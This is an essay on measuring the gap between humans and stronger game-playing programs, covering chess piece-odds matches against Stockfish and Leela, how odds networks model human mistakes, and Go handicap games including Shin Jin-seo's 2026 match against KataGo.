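The researchers first looked for concepts inside AlphaZero's neural network, treating each one as a pattern of activity. They searched for simple patterns that could explain a whole sequence of moves, using both the network and the continuations that AlphaZero had examined. They kept a concept only if it contained information that was present in AlphaZero's games and absent from human games, and if it was teachable, meaning that another AI agent with no knowledge of the concept could learn and use it. They turned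 the remaining concepts into chess puzzles, each a position in which AlphaZero's move illustrates the concept.

In one of these positions, most chess players would capture with a rook and continue on the king's side. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row to start regrouping on the other side of the board, and Schut and colleagues describe this as the only plan that keeps White's advantage. After studying examples of AlphaZero's choices, all four grandmasters became better at finding the moves that fitted its concepts. Their comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

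The positions were far from a random sample of the moves that make AlphaZero stronger than people. The second filter removed ideas that another agent couldn't learn, and the grandmasters who studied the rest were among the people best able to learn them. The experiment therefore shows that the best human players can learn some of AlphaZero's extra knowledge, but not what share. Even if grandmasters could learn only a tenth of it, a search for teachable ideas would tend to find that tenth.

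Schut and colleagues suspect that people miss such moves because they have learned which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero has no such habits. An experiment by Saariluoma, which Gobet also describes, supports the claim about people. When two sequences of moves both led to checkmate, masters usually chose the familiar one even though it took longer. Experts calculate much less because they consider only a few moves, but this can also make them miss a better one. AlphaGo's 37th move in one game against the Go champion Lee Sedol surprised both Lee and the commentators, and may be an example of a move that experts overlook for this reason.

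### Finding a move, recognising it and valuing it

Finding a strong move, recognising one when shown it, and estimating its value are separate abilities. Someone judging a stronger machine relies mostly on the last two, but nearly all of these experiments test the first. De Groot, Gobet, and Connors and colleagues asked players to choose a move, and the Elo ratings in four-in-a-row come from complete games. Even Schut and colleagues measured how often grandmasters, after some teaching, found the kind of move AlphaZero plays. The grandmasters' ability to learn from examples implies some recognition. Their appreciation of the plans is weaker evidence, because they knew the plans came from a much stronger player.

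Van Opheusden and colleagues came closer to testing recognition when they gave 40 people two moves in a position and asked which was better. The fitted program correctly predicted 58.6% of their answers. A comparison program that always made an objectively correct move predicted the answers less well, so the players were evidently not just picking the right move. The positions were deliberately difficult, and the task did not require either move to come from a stronger player.

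The same 40 people also evaluated whole positions, which is closer to valuing. The reported result is again how well the program predicted their evaluations (a correlation of 0.377). More useful work by Dennis Holding and colleagues, cited by Gobet, found that stronger chess players are better at evaluating both the current position and positions several moves ahead. If so, the people furthest behind, who most need to estimate the gap, are the worst equipped to do it.

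A person can see most of what matters in a position and still badly misjudge who is ahead. In one of de Groot's memory tests, players saw a position with 22 pieces for five seconds. White had a dangerous-looking attack, but Black was two pieces ahead. Euwe concluded that Black was winning. An expert-level player put 17 of the pieces in the right place, yet believed that the two sides had equal material and that White was better. With more time he would surely have counted the pieces correctly, but longer inspection might not correct such a mistake in a domain where there are no pieces to count.

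None of these experiments tests the third ability directly, because none asks people to estimate how much a stronger player's move is worth, or to grade or rank players better than themselves. Recognizing a better move wouldn't demonstrate this ability, since someone could prefer AlphaZero's queen move to the rook capture every time without knowing whether it improves White's chances by 2% or by 40%.

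A direct test would ask players how much each of two moves changes the expected score, then compare their answers with the results of many games continued from both positions. The researchers would have to specify who plays those games. AlphaZero's queen move begins a long regrouping and may be worth very little to a player who doesn't know how to continue. A grandmaster who values the move by imagining how they would play on could estimate their own chances correctly and still badly underestimate AlphaZero's.

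## Chess matches in which the machine starts without a piece

The value of an extra piece depends on how well the player can use it. In 2023 the blogger titotal, an ordinary amateur, played Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs, to test how much extra pieces would help. titotal's online ratings corresponded to roughly 1100 on FIDE's scale, and Stockfish's estimated rating was 3549. At that gap, the Elo formula gives the amateur about one chance in 1.3 million in an even game. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal reports that removing some of Stockfish's pieces greatly improved those odds.

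| Stockfish starts without | Games | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | One loss, about 90% wins |
| Two bishops | 4 | Two wins, two losses |
| Rook | About 50 | First draw after about 20 games, first win about 30 games later |
| Knight | A few | All lost |

titotal's strategy was to avoid gross blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. In Shannon's piece values, a side without its queen has 30 points against 39, so the opponent has 30% more. Once both sides have traded off their bishops and knights, the count is 18 against 27, and the advantage has grown to 50%. The machine also has fewer pieces left with which to set traps. Stockfish still won pawns and the occasional piece, but rarely enough to make up for the queen.

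A reader of the essay had estimated that titotal had a 1% chance of winning at queen odds. Nine wins in ten games would be compatible with a true win rate as low as 55%, but not with 1%. The four games at two-bishop odds are too few to establish much.

The rook results show that a piece's nominal value poorly predicts its effect. A rook counts only one point less than two bishops, yet titotal won about half the games with two-bishop odds and only about 2% with rook odds. A rook starts in the corner and often does little until late in the game, so titotal played the opening on nearly equal terms with Stockfish. Titotal had usually lost most of the advantage by the time the extra rook came into play.

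titotal ran the experiment to question the idea that a much more intelligent agent wins whatever resources its opponent has. It shows that an amateur can beat this version of Stockfish with an extra queen. The program ran at the top level offered by the chess site Lichess, which allows it one second per move, and titotal still won easily at queen odds when it had longer to think. But Stockfish's rating comes from games that start level, and playing well without a queen requires something else.

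### Why Stockfish is poor at giving odds

Stockfish scores a move by the position it leads to after the opponent's best replies, much as Shannon's program did. This works well in an even game, where a trick that fails against the best reply can ruin a good position. A program that starts without its queen is already losing against best play, so it can win only if the opponent makes mistakes. A search based on the opponent's best replies does little to find moves that make mistakes likely.

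A program that is a piece down can lower its expected score by assuming that its opponent will always find the best reply. Suppose it can either trade queens, after which it will score 0.10 on average, or sacrifice a pawn. After the sacrifice, its expected score is 0.05 if the opponent finds the one good reply and 0.90 otherwise. A program that assumes the best reply trades queens. But if the opponent finds that reply 70% of the time, the sacrifice has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.90, or about 0.31, three times that of the trade. The sacrifice is the better choice unless the opponent finds the reply more than 94% of the time.

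The program therefore needs an opponent model, an assumption about how its opponent will choose moves, including the errors the opponent will make. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes and runs a group of programs built for odds games, applies this idea in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024). When two moves are equally good against perfect play, he prefers the one with the better expected result, which may depend on the opponent.

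A Lichess player rated about 2100 reported beating Stockfish 16 at rook odds on the first attempt, but needing more than 50 games to beat one of Kaufman's programs when it started without its queen. Each side had only a minute plus a second per move in those games, so time pressure was probably part of the difficulty.

### How the Leela programs model a weaker opponent

Kaufman's programs are versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. For each position, its neural network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and gives each move a probability, which is used to choose which moves to search first. The engine's developers adapted it to odds games in three stages.

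The first knight-odds program used a setting called contempt. The user enters the two players' ratings, and the program adjusts its estimated chances of a win, draw and loss to match. A position that would be hopeless against an equal may then look playable, especially if it is complicated, and the search favours such positions. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) explains that the program was set for a 3300 player facing a 2800 one. Contempt doesn't change the move probabilities, so *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) recommends searching at least 10,000 positions before relying on the result.

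Contempt worked less well as more pieces came off the board. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the network was especially poor without its bishops and played as if they were still there. It had learned from ordinary games, where such positions rarely arise.

The developers then trained networks specifically for odds. They had Leela play with a piece missing against networks that imitate human moves, and used these games to retrain an existing strong network. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman says this took between 100,000 and 500,000 games, far fewer than training from scratch would need. Another developer explains in the same discussion that the two sides never swap colours. The network therefore learns to play at odds with one colour and to predict human replies with the other, so its move probabilities reflect human mistakes. The Go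 program KataGo gets a little training of a similar kind.

The third change was to the search. Leela's search makes many passes through the possible continuations, and at each turn it favours moves that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried. This creates a problem at the opponent's turns, because with enough passes the search finds the best replies and ends up expecting them. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, solves it by limiting how much the simulated opponent can learn:

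1. At the machine's own turns, the search follows the usual rule throughout.
2. At an opponent's turn, it follows the usual rule until it has visited that position a set number of times.
3. It then freezes the share of visits each reply has received, and on every later pass chooses a reply at random in those proportions.

Suppose the limit is ten visits, and three of the opponent's possible replies have received six, three and one. If further search shows that the third reply wins, an ordinary search will send almost all later visits to it. Search-contempt continues to send only 10% there, as though the opponent would overlook the reply nine times out of ten. The machine can therefore search its own moves more deeply without assuming a stronger opponent.

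Joshi tested both searches at queen odds against the same fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, increasing the number of positions searched per move from 800 to 20,000 made the machine play worse. For this reason, the developers had been limiting its search to about 800 positions per move at queen odds and 20,000 at knight odds. At 20,000 positions, changing only how the search treats the opponent raised the win rate from 25% to 82%, a gain of about 450 Elo points if those percentages are treated as scores. The gain against people online was about 150 points, close to the 160 calculated from the table for 800 positions.

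A program that relies on tricks can also blunder as a result. A developer in Kaufman's discussion says that newer versions divide their effort between ordinary search, which prevents most blunders, and search against the frozen replies.

### Knight and rook matches

The table gives the main results. Time limits are in minutes for the whole game plus seconds per move, so 3+2 is fast "blitz" chess and 60+30 is slow "classical" chess. The limits apply to the human, since Leela usually moves within a second or two.

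| Opponent and date | Machine's handicap | Human's time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | Knight | 5+3, then shorter | 3–7 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Knight | Mostly 3+2 | 9½–4½ |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | 60+30 | 3½–4½ |
| Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | 8½–½ |
| Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | 14–2 |
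| Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | Rook | 3+2 | 9½–4½ |
| Jerusalem players, November 2025 | Rook | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | Queen for knight | 3+1 | 14–20 |

Sadler (2024) reports in *GM David Navara* that Navara prepared by playing through more than 250 of the machine's games and settling on five principles, including exchanging queens where possible and keeping the position quiet. He won the first two games so easily that he shortened his thinking time, and both of his losses came after that. In the previous month, the program had scored 92% over 1,123 games in which it started without the same knight it lacked in half of the match, but few of those opponents are likely to have prepared as Navara did.

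Navara faced an ordinary Leela network using the contempt setting, while Liang, whose rating was almost identical, faced one trained for odds. At 3+2, Navara scored 4½ out of 6 and Liang 2 out of 10, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). By the Elo formula, the machine's performance at knight odds had improved by about 430 points in under nine months. This figure is very rough because there were so few games, and the two men may not be equally good at this kind of chess. But the earlier match with Lenderman also suggests an improvement. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) compares that result with the previous best at this time limit, the engine Komodo Dragon's 7 out of 21 against grandmasters at knight odds.

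Benjamin was rated more than 200 points below Navara and Liang, but he had an hour for each game. He won the first two games, lost one and drew the other five. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes Kaufman, who described the last draw as a miracle for the machine, which had a losing endgame. After the first three games, the developers raised the search limit from 20,000 positions to 30,000 and the machine scored better, though Kaufman acknowledged that this could be a coincidence. The machine did worse without its queen's-side knight than without its king's-side knight.

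Caruana, then second in the world rankings, played at blitz speed in the same week and got one draw in nine games. Nakamura did better than his peers. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, with no wins. A grandmaster with an hour on the clock thus beat a machine that the world's best players rarely drew against in games of a few minutes.

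With rook odds, Nakamura's score rose from 12.5% to 32%, a gain of about 210 points by the Elo formula. Some of that gain came from moving first, since he had White in eight of the 14 games and the Leela developers put the difference between White and Black in odds chess at about 100 points. Allowing for this leaves roughly 150 points for having an extra rook instead of an extra knight. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, notes that the machine moved to faster hardware between the matches, which probably offset some of the benefit of the larger odds.

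### The Jerusalem games

The most careful test at rook odds took place at a chess club in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. The organisers offered prize money for wins and draws. They also had the players in one place, which made cheating with an engine difficult. The machine won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. The machine played up to 12 games at once on a home computer.

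Its score was 18 + 4 = 22 points out of 31, or 71%. The Elo formula gives the rating difference for that score as

400 × log₁₀(22/9) ≈ 155

The opponents' average rating was 2166, so the performance rating was 2321, as the organisers reported. With only 31 games, luck could have affected this figure considerably. If the games were independent, its 95% range is roughly 2220 to 2460. Twelve of the 17 rook-odds players were between 12 and 23 years old, and improving juniors are often better than their ratings suggest. If that was true of these players, 2321 is too low.

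The machine also performed better against stronger players. Its performance rating was 2417 in its 17 games against titled players, which implies only about 2200 in the other 14. Leela Chess Zero's explanation is that the program is set up to face an opponent strong enough to score 50% at the handicap, so after a bad opening it will repeat moves for a draw. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones play on and often lose. An opponent model that suits a master can therefore give away half-points to weaker players, which makes the machine's advantage over them look smaller than it is.

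Winning with the extra rook required very accurate play. Lichess gives each player an accuracy percentage based on Stockfish's analysis, and nobody won a rook-odds game with less than 97%. Some players lost with 90–92%. In most of its wins, the machine kept the position so complicated that its opponent eventually missed something.

### Queen for knight

In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could score above 50% over 30 consecutive blitz games against a program that gave up its queen in return for a knight. International masters and grandmasters did so badly at 3+0 that he added a second per move after about 300 games. Several days later, Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2700, won the prize by 20 to 14. He credited earlier practice against the queen-odds program. Nobody else made an even score at that time limit.

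Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) puts the program's performance at about 2580 on FIDE's blitz scale. It also says that beating the machine took more than 70 moves on average, which helps explain why an extra second per move mattered. On 21 March, Kaufman opened a second challenge in which the machine starts without either knight. To win the prize, a player needed more wins than losses, with at least ten wins, at 3+0. Kaufman thought this would probably take another player who had passed 2700, but said he could be wrong.

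### Why a piece is not a fixed unit

Kaufman's experience suggests that the value of a knight in Elo points varies, which makes these handicaps harder to use. titotal quotes his estimates of the Elo gap two people must have for the stronger to give up a knight and still score 50%.

| Stronger player | Weaker player | Value of the knight in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
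| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 |

One coach thought an extra knight might be worth only about 50 rating points to an average eight-year-old, who is likely to lose a piece by accident anyway, but around 1,000 if the weaker player is an international master. These figures are his estimates, but their direction makes sense because a player must keep the extra piece for a long time before it decides the game.

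The figure of 1,000 points is also hard to use for measuring a machine. An international master is typically rated about 2400, so evidence for that figure must come from games against engines rated around 3400, which makes it circular to use the figure to check an engine's rating. A break-even result at knight odds is solid evidence that the machine can give that player a knight, but it doesn't independently measure the gap between them in Elo points.

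A piece's value also depends on the time control. The Leela Chess Zero project collected 59 rook-odds blitz games, mostly at 3+2, against grandmasters in the world's top 50. The machine scored 75% against an average rating of 2714, a performance rating of 2909. In Jerusalem, with the same handicap and hours to think, its performance rating was 2321. The difference is nearly 600 points, somewhat more than the usually estimated gap of about 500 between the quality of ordinary blitz and classical chess. The comparison is loose because the opponents were very different groups, but a machine without a rook evidently loses much of its edge when people have time to check for tricks. The project now estimates that a classical match would be fair against a player rated about 2400 at rook odds or about 2600 at knight odds, though there is little classical evidence for the knight-odds estimate.

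Even the relative values of the pieces depend on the stage of the game. The Leela Chess Zero project argues that the familiar values of 3, 5 and 9 for a knight, rook and queen apply to endgames. If removing the pawn in front of the king's-side bishop counts as 1, its estimates for the starting position are about 3 for a knight, 4 for a rook and 8 for a queen. The rook's lower value at the start fits both titotal's trouble with the cornered rook and Nakamura's modest gain from it.

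The machine's model of its opponent may matter most. If titotal's 90% score at queen odds is right, a player rated around 720 should break even against Stockfish playing without its queen. The Leela Chess Zero project says that breaking even with its queen-odds program in blitz takes nearly the strength of an international master, or about 2400. The two break-even ratings differ by about 1,700 points, even though the missing piece is the same. If the blitz clock accounts for 600 of those points, more than 1,000 remain. This calculation is crude because titotal's rating was an estimate from an online converter, but the difference is far too large for an error in that estimate to explain.

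### Forecasts that missed in both directions

The reader who gave titotal a 1% chance overestimated the machine, and the program's developers apparently did too before the Navara match. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* gives an early estimate, based on some 140 games, of about 2700 on FIDE's blitz scale at knight odds. That implied an even match against Navara, who was rated 2688, but he won 7–3, which implies a performance of about 2540 for the machine. A gap that large could easily arise by chance in ten games, and Navara himself didn't know what to expect, since his training games had gone both ways.

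Later forecasts mostly underestimated the machine. Kaufman thought the match with Liang would probably be close, but Liang won one game and lost six. Before the Benjamin match, an international master gave Leela "very slim chances" of winning a single game, based on an earlier version's match. Leela won one game but lost the match. The forecaster had to allow for a weaker grandmaster and a much improved program, which both favored Leela, and a longer time limit, which favored Benjamin.

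Even people with experience of the machine made such errors. After losing 14–2 with an extra knight, Nakamura expected an extra rook to make more difference than it did, and the size of his defeat surprised him. Kaufman, who had tested the programs more than anyone, had also predicted that rook odds in blitz would be competitive for him. These forecasts are not a random sample, because people are more likely to report a prediction that failed. Most concern a single match, so they can't establish how often chess players misjudge a handicap.

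The errors seem to have come from relying on real evidence about a strong machine that concerned a different task or a different version. Early optimists about Stockfish assumed its strength in ordinary chess would carry over to a position with no queen. Later pessimists about Leela relied on results from before the developers improved its opponent model, or on piece values that don't apply at the start of a game.

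A break-even handicap found with one program is only a lower limit on how much material a machine could give up. The Leela networks learned from games against imitations of strong players in general. A network trained on one person's games might find that person's particular mistakes and start with even less material.

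## Go matches with handicap stones

Go handicaps have a finer scale than chess odds, which come in a few uneven steps that each take away a piece the machine normally plays with. In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who surrounds more territory wins. Black moves first, so White gets compensation points called komi, usually 6.5 or 7.5. In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and starts with two or more stones on the board. White's komi drops to half a point, which only prevents a draw.

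Players who want smaller steps can change the komi instead. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told Frank Lantz in an interview that he practises against the program KataGo with 35 extra points and no extra stones. Organisers can also combine the two. In December 2019, Lee Sedol, whom AlphaGo had beaten in 2016, played a program with both a handicap stone and komi, so his advantage was smaller than the usual one stone. *Human vs AI handicap go* (Smith, 2019) reports that he won the first game and lost the second.

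A handicap in points doesn't change the opening position, so the machine still plays the game it learned, which isn't true of Leela when it starts a chess game without its bishops. Handicap stones also change the opening position, but KataGo's training includes some games that start with them.

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, suggest ranking players by the number of points they need to win half their games. Their program, also called SAI, estimates a player's chance of winning with x bonus points as

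1/(1 + e^(−β(α + x)))

where α is the margin the program expects and β shows how certain that margin is. A player who is 10 points behind has an α of −10 and breaks even with 10 bonus points. With only 5, the player's chance is 27% if β is 0.2 and less than 1% if β is 1. β rises towards the end of a game, when little can still change. On a small 9-by-9 board, SAI beat a professional-level player despite a 6-point handicap.

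### What a stone is worth

One move at the start of a game is worth about twice the komi. Suppose komi is 6.5 points and Black passes on the first turn. White then moves first, and Black would have to receive 6.5 points instead of giving them for the game to be fair, so the pass loses 13 points. A two-stone handicap is like White passing once, which loses 13 points, and giving up komi, which loses another 6.5. The total is 19.5 points, or one and a half moves.

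antti (2020), in *Table*, checked this arithmetic with KataGo, which can estimate a lead in points. The program put two stones at 21.5 points, three at 35, five at 64 and nine at 122.5, with each extra stone adding between 12.5 and 16.5. The larger figures are less reliable. KataGo's direct estimate for nine stones was only 110.7 points, and antti got the higher number by looking for the komi at which the program rated the game even. A reader added that a 1969 book had put nine stones at about 140 points, based on games between professionals.

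### What a stone does to the result

Points alone don't show how often an extra stone changes the winner, and comparing games with different handicaps is misleading. On the Go server KGS, White won more often in games with larger handicaps, because players give more stones only to much weaker opponents. Mori (2016), in *Estimating the Handicap Effect in the Go Game*, used a feature of the server's rules to avoid this problem.

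KGS sorts players into whole grades, and the difference between two players' grades sets the handicap. Its rating graphs also show how close each player is to the next grade. Mori compared opponents just above a grade boundary with opponents just below it. The two groups are almost equally strong, but those below the boundary receive one more step of handicap, so a sudden drop in White's win rate at the boundary measures the effect of that step. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design. Mori applied it to 895,050 games that 47,348 players played between March 2013 and May 2014.

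Removing White's komi lowered White's chance of winning by 25 to 30 percentage points. Moving from no komi to two handicap stones lowered it by another 30 to 45 points, a third stone by 20 to 30, and a fourth by 20 to 50. Mori summarises the effect as about 30 points per step. The second stone had a larger effect than the komi, which fits antti's count of the stone as a whole move and the komi as half a move.

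The figure of 30 percentage points applies to fairly even games and can't be added up over several stones. It is easier to use when converted to Elo, where a stone that cuts White's expected score from 65% to 35% is worth about 215 Elo points. Most KGS players are amateurs, although Mori deliberately included the top 100 on the server. Strong players benefit more from each stone, so 215 Elo points is probably too low for professionals.

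### How KataGo learned to give handicaps

KataGo is an open-source program by David Wu that learned mainly by playing against itself. *KataGo new run*, which Wu wrote as lightvector, describes how he trained it for handicap games. In a small share of its practice games, one side searches up to eight times as much as the other but starts behind in stones or points. An extra input indicates which side the neural network is playing. The network learns that messy positions help the side with more search, and it learns to play solidly as the other side. Because one network plays both sides, it also learns to avoid any trick that works too well.

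In a handicap game against a person, a user can specify that White is the stronger side. The search works as usual, but the network rates positions higher for White when a weaker player is likely to mishandle them. After this training, KataGo stopped opening high-handicap games by invading all four corners, an opening that Wu suspected had made the game too easy for Black.

This opponent model is much weaker than that of the Leela odds networks, because the weaker side is KataGo with less search rather than an imitation of a person. Wu considers the effect minor and says the program plays too "honestly" at high handicaps. He thinks top human players would do better than KataGo when giving more than six stones to much weaker players. He says anyone who wanted a strong handicap program should start with the millions of human games available online.

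### Shin Jin-seo's match

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026. He received two stones, worth about 18.5 points according to the broadcasters' software. According to Son in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, he chose that handicap because he thought an even game was hopeless and three stones would favour him. He earned 50 million won (about $34,000) per game and stood to earn another 50 million for each win, plus a car if he won two.

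Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that the program also had to stop calculating during Shin's turns. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards. 경향신문's *알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’* reports that Shin used a newer model for his own analysis but expected the two systems to be about equally strong.

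Nobody outside the organisation seems sure whether KataGo's handicap mode was on. Morse told Lantz that some of the handicap features were "tuned down a little bit", and that the sponsors may switch the mode on for a rematch next year. But he took KataGo's second move in the first game as a sign that the mode was active, because he considers the move "astoundingly unlikely" without it.

That move approached Shin's corner stone from three spaces away. Shin thought it might have lost KataGo about a point, but it made a month of preparation useless. According to Morse, Shin decided that the program was trying to exploit him and defended too much, then tried to make up for it by starting a fight in the centre. On move 103 he tried to separate two white groups, and the software's estimate favoured White for the first time. He resigned after 245 moves, 28.8 points behind and with almost two hours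 left on his clock.

In the second game, Shin used memorized moves to reduce the area still in play. When KataGo invaded a corner, he steered the game into one of the longest known joseki, which are worked-out sequences of moves like chess openings. He could have ended it simply but chose a more complex version. The players made 53 moves in about five minutes and settled roughly a quarter of the board, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. That left KataGo less room to create complications, and Shin still had most of his lead and nearly all his time.

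According to Morse, KataGo rated the sequence as very hard for Black because the program does not account for people memorising joseki. If handicap mode was off, however, KataGo would have modelled Black as playing as well as itself, so it would not have chosen the sequence for being hard for a human. Either way, Shin knew the correct replies from studying with KataGo.

He had promised to avoid fighting, but in the middle game he cut White's large central group in two. His estimated chance of winning fell to 89% at one point. 서울신문's *역시 ‘신공지능’! 최강 바둑 인공지능 꺾었다* (2026) describes how he then gave up three stones in the centre to regain control and won by 4.5 points after 290 moves. He told the Korea JoongAng Daily that he had checked the clock before cutting and would not have cut had he been short of time. A shorter time limit would therefore have changed at least one important decision.

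The third game was much calmer. Shin concentrated on territory, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%. He won by 11.5 points after 221 moves, The Korea Times reports. Researchers have found strategies that beat KataGo by exploiting its blind spots, but Morse says Shin's wins did not rely on them.

Shin gave back 14 points of his 18.5-point lead in the second game and only 7 in the third. Morse notes that losing 7 points would leave Black about level in a game with no handicap stones and no komi, but he doesn't believe Shin could play KataGo on those terms. A player can give up points to simplify the position only with a large lead. Maximising its score is also only part of KataGo's objective. Shin observed that it doesn't take desperate risks when behind. A program that did might lose by more on average but win more games.

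The win percentages on the broadcast can mislead in a similar way. They gave Shin a 99% chance at the start of each game, but KataGo's ordinary estimate is based on two equally strong players continuing from the position. Shin knew that this lead offered little protection, and said before the match that anything below 98% in the opening or middle game would be a danger sign.

### Forecasts of the handicap

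The Korea Times reports that many experts would have considered a single win a success, and that some analysts thought six stones might be necessary. It doesn't name the analysts or give their reasons. An official at the Korea Baduk Association told 박 (*인류 최강 신진서, '2점 접바둑'으로 '최강 AI' 이길까*) that other professionals could not hold out against KataGo with three stones and sometimes lost with four. Wu, however, had earlier estimated the gap to the very best players at about two stones.

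Much of the evidence for a larger gap came from fast games. FineArt, another strong program, gives professionals two stones on the Fox Go server, with one minute per move. Morse says it wins about 90% of these games, or slightly fewer against the very best players. In April 2026, a test event called BlueSpot gave professionals five minutes of basic time per game against an unidentified program. xela (2026) collected the results in *Code Name*.

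| Games | Stones | Human's time | Human's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineArt against professionals | 2 | 1 minute per move | About 10% wins |
| BlueSpot | 3 | 5 minutes, then 30 seconds per move | Lost 1, on time |
| BlueSpot | 4 | Same | Won 1 |
| BlueSpot | 5 | Same | Won 1, lost 2 |
| BlueSpot | 6 | Same | Won 2 |
| Shin against KataGo | 2 | 5 hours, then 30 seconds per move | Won 2, lost 1 |

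Professionals lost to the program twice with five stones and beat it twice with six, but these results may not show that they needed six. A player in the forum discussion *Anyone else looking forward to this?* thought the losers at five stones had made mistakes far below professional standard, and suspected a technical problem in the game lost on time. The program also seemed to rely on trick moves, which would work best against people with little time and little practice at handicap games.

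Wu didn't explain how he arrived at two stones, so it isn't certain what he knew that others didn't. His estimate was for the very best professionals, playing with tournament-like time limits and not targeting the program's particular faults, and the match met all these conditions. He said he could believe three or four stones for some weaker professionals or for extremely fast games, because short time limits favour programs. He also knew how little KataGo had learned about human mistakes. Someone who knew only that it was overwhelmingly strong in even games could easily have assumed it would be just as good at recovering from a handicap, as early optimists did with Stockfish.

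Before receiving the invitation, Shin had never beaten a comparable program with two stones and never lost to one with three, according to 류 (2026), in *인공지능 잡으러 신공지능이 간다…신진서 “2승 이상 거두고 싶다”*. That put his break-even handicap between two and three stones. Once he began preparing seriously, he started winning at two stones, and he raised his goal from one win to two or three. He put his chances at under 10% if a game turned into a fight and at 60–70% or more if he reached the endgame with some lead left.

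KataGo lost to Shin even though it was probably stronger than FineArt. A participant in the same forum discussion says that KataGo had overtaken FineArt by May 2024 and kept improving. But Shin is much stronger than the average professional, had hours to think, and had prepared for this one opponent with a large prize at stake. KataGo couldn't use his thinking time and may have been playing without its handicap mode. All these differences favoured Shin, and the results can't show how much each contributed.

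The gap also depends on what people have learned. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, told The Korea Times that without ten years of training with AI, even three stones would have been difficult.

### What three games can establish

If Shin had only the 10% chance per game that FineArt's opponents have, the probability that he would win at least two games out of three is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

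or 2.8%. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that he was doing better than they do. It says much less about how much better. The 95% interval for a player's true chance of winning, after two wins in three games, runs from about 9% to 99%.

Mori's estimate lets us test the forecasts against the result. The table assumes that each missing stone lowers Black's strength by 215 Elo points and that the games are independent.

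| Handicap Shin would need to break even | His chance per game with two stones | Chance of winning at least two of three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 stones | 50% | 50% |
| 3 stones | 22% | 13% |
| 4 stones | 8% | 1.7% |
| 6 stones | 0.7% | 0.015% |

If he needed six stones, he would win such a match about once in 7,000 attempts. Each stone probably makes more difference between professionals than between amateurs, which would make the result even less likely. Three games are enough to reject the six-stone forecast under these conditions, but too few to tell whether the right number is two or three. Wu's estimate fit the result well, but an estimate of three stones would not have been badly wrong either.

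The same calculation makes FineArt's record less surprising. A 10% chance of winning corresponds to a deficit of about 380 Elo points, or not quite two stones at Mori's rate. The average professional would then need almost four stones in fast games, and fewer if stones are worth more at that level. This is close to the three or four stones that Wu thought possible for weaker players or very short time limits.

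Shin's games were not really independent. He changed his opening after the first loss and said that the day's rest helped him recover, so his chances in the third game may have been better than in the first. He said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. The sponsors hope to hold a match every year, perhaps letting KataGo compute during its opponent's turns. At three games a year, measuring a success rate near 50% to within ten percentage points would take 32 years, even if neither side changed.

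### The distance to perfect play

No machine could give a human a larger handicap than a perfect player could. Go Seigen, one of the great players of the 20th century, reportedly said that a game against God would be uncertain with two stones, that he would be quite sure of winning with three, and that he would bet his life on four. A player recalled the remark in xela's discussion, and it dates from before anyone had played a program stronger than the best humans.

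Morse is fairly confident that KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play. He also thinks, with less confidence, that the gap is no more than the komi, about 7 or 8 points. His main reason is that the best programs can barely beat one another. At Shin's level, a one-point mistake is almost severe, while KataGo's games against itself are decided by losses of perhaps a tenth of a point.

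Close games between similar programs are weak evidence, however, because the programs may share misunderstandings. When checking the value of nine stones, antti noticed that a program that misjudges a position will misjudge it for both players. Morse accepts that KataGo makes mistakes. In commentaries on his own games, Shin has sometimes said that a move other than the program's recommendation was correct.

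Nobody can settle the question by calculation. Wu explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that researchers have rigorously solved Go on a 5-by-5 board but not on a 6-by-6 one. On a 9-by-9 board, he guesses that the best programs play perfectly most of the time with specialised training and a search of millions of continuations per move. Yet his own collection of 9-by-9 openings contains many positions where KataGo estimates one side's chance of winning at 70%, whereas the result of each would be known if the game were solved.

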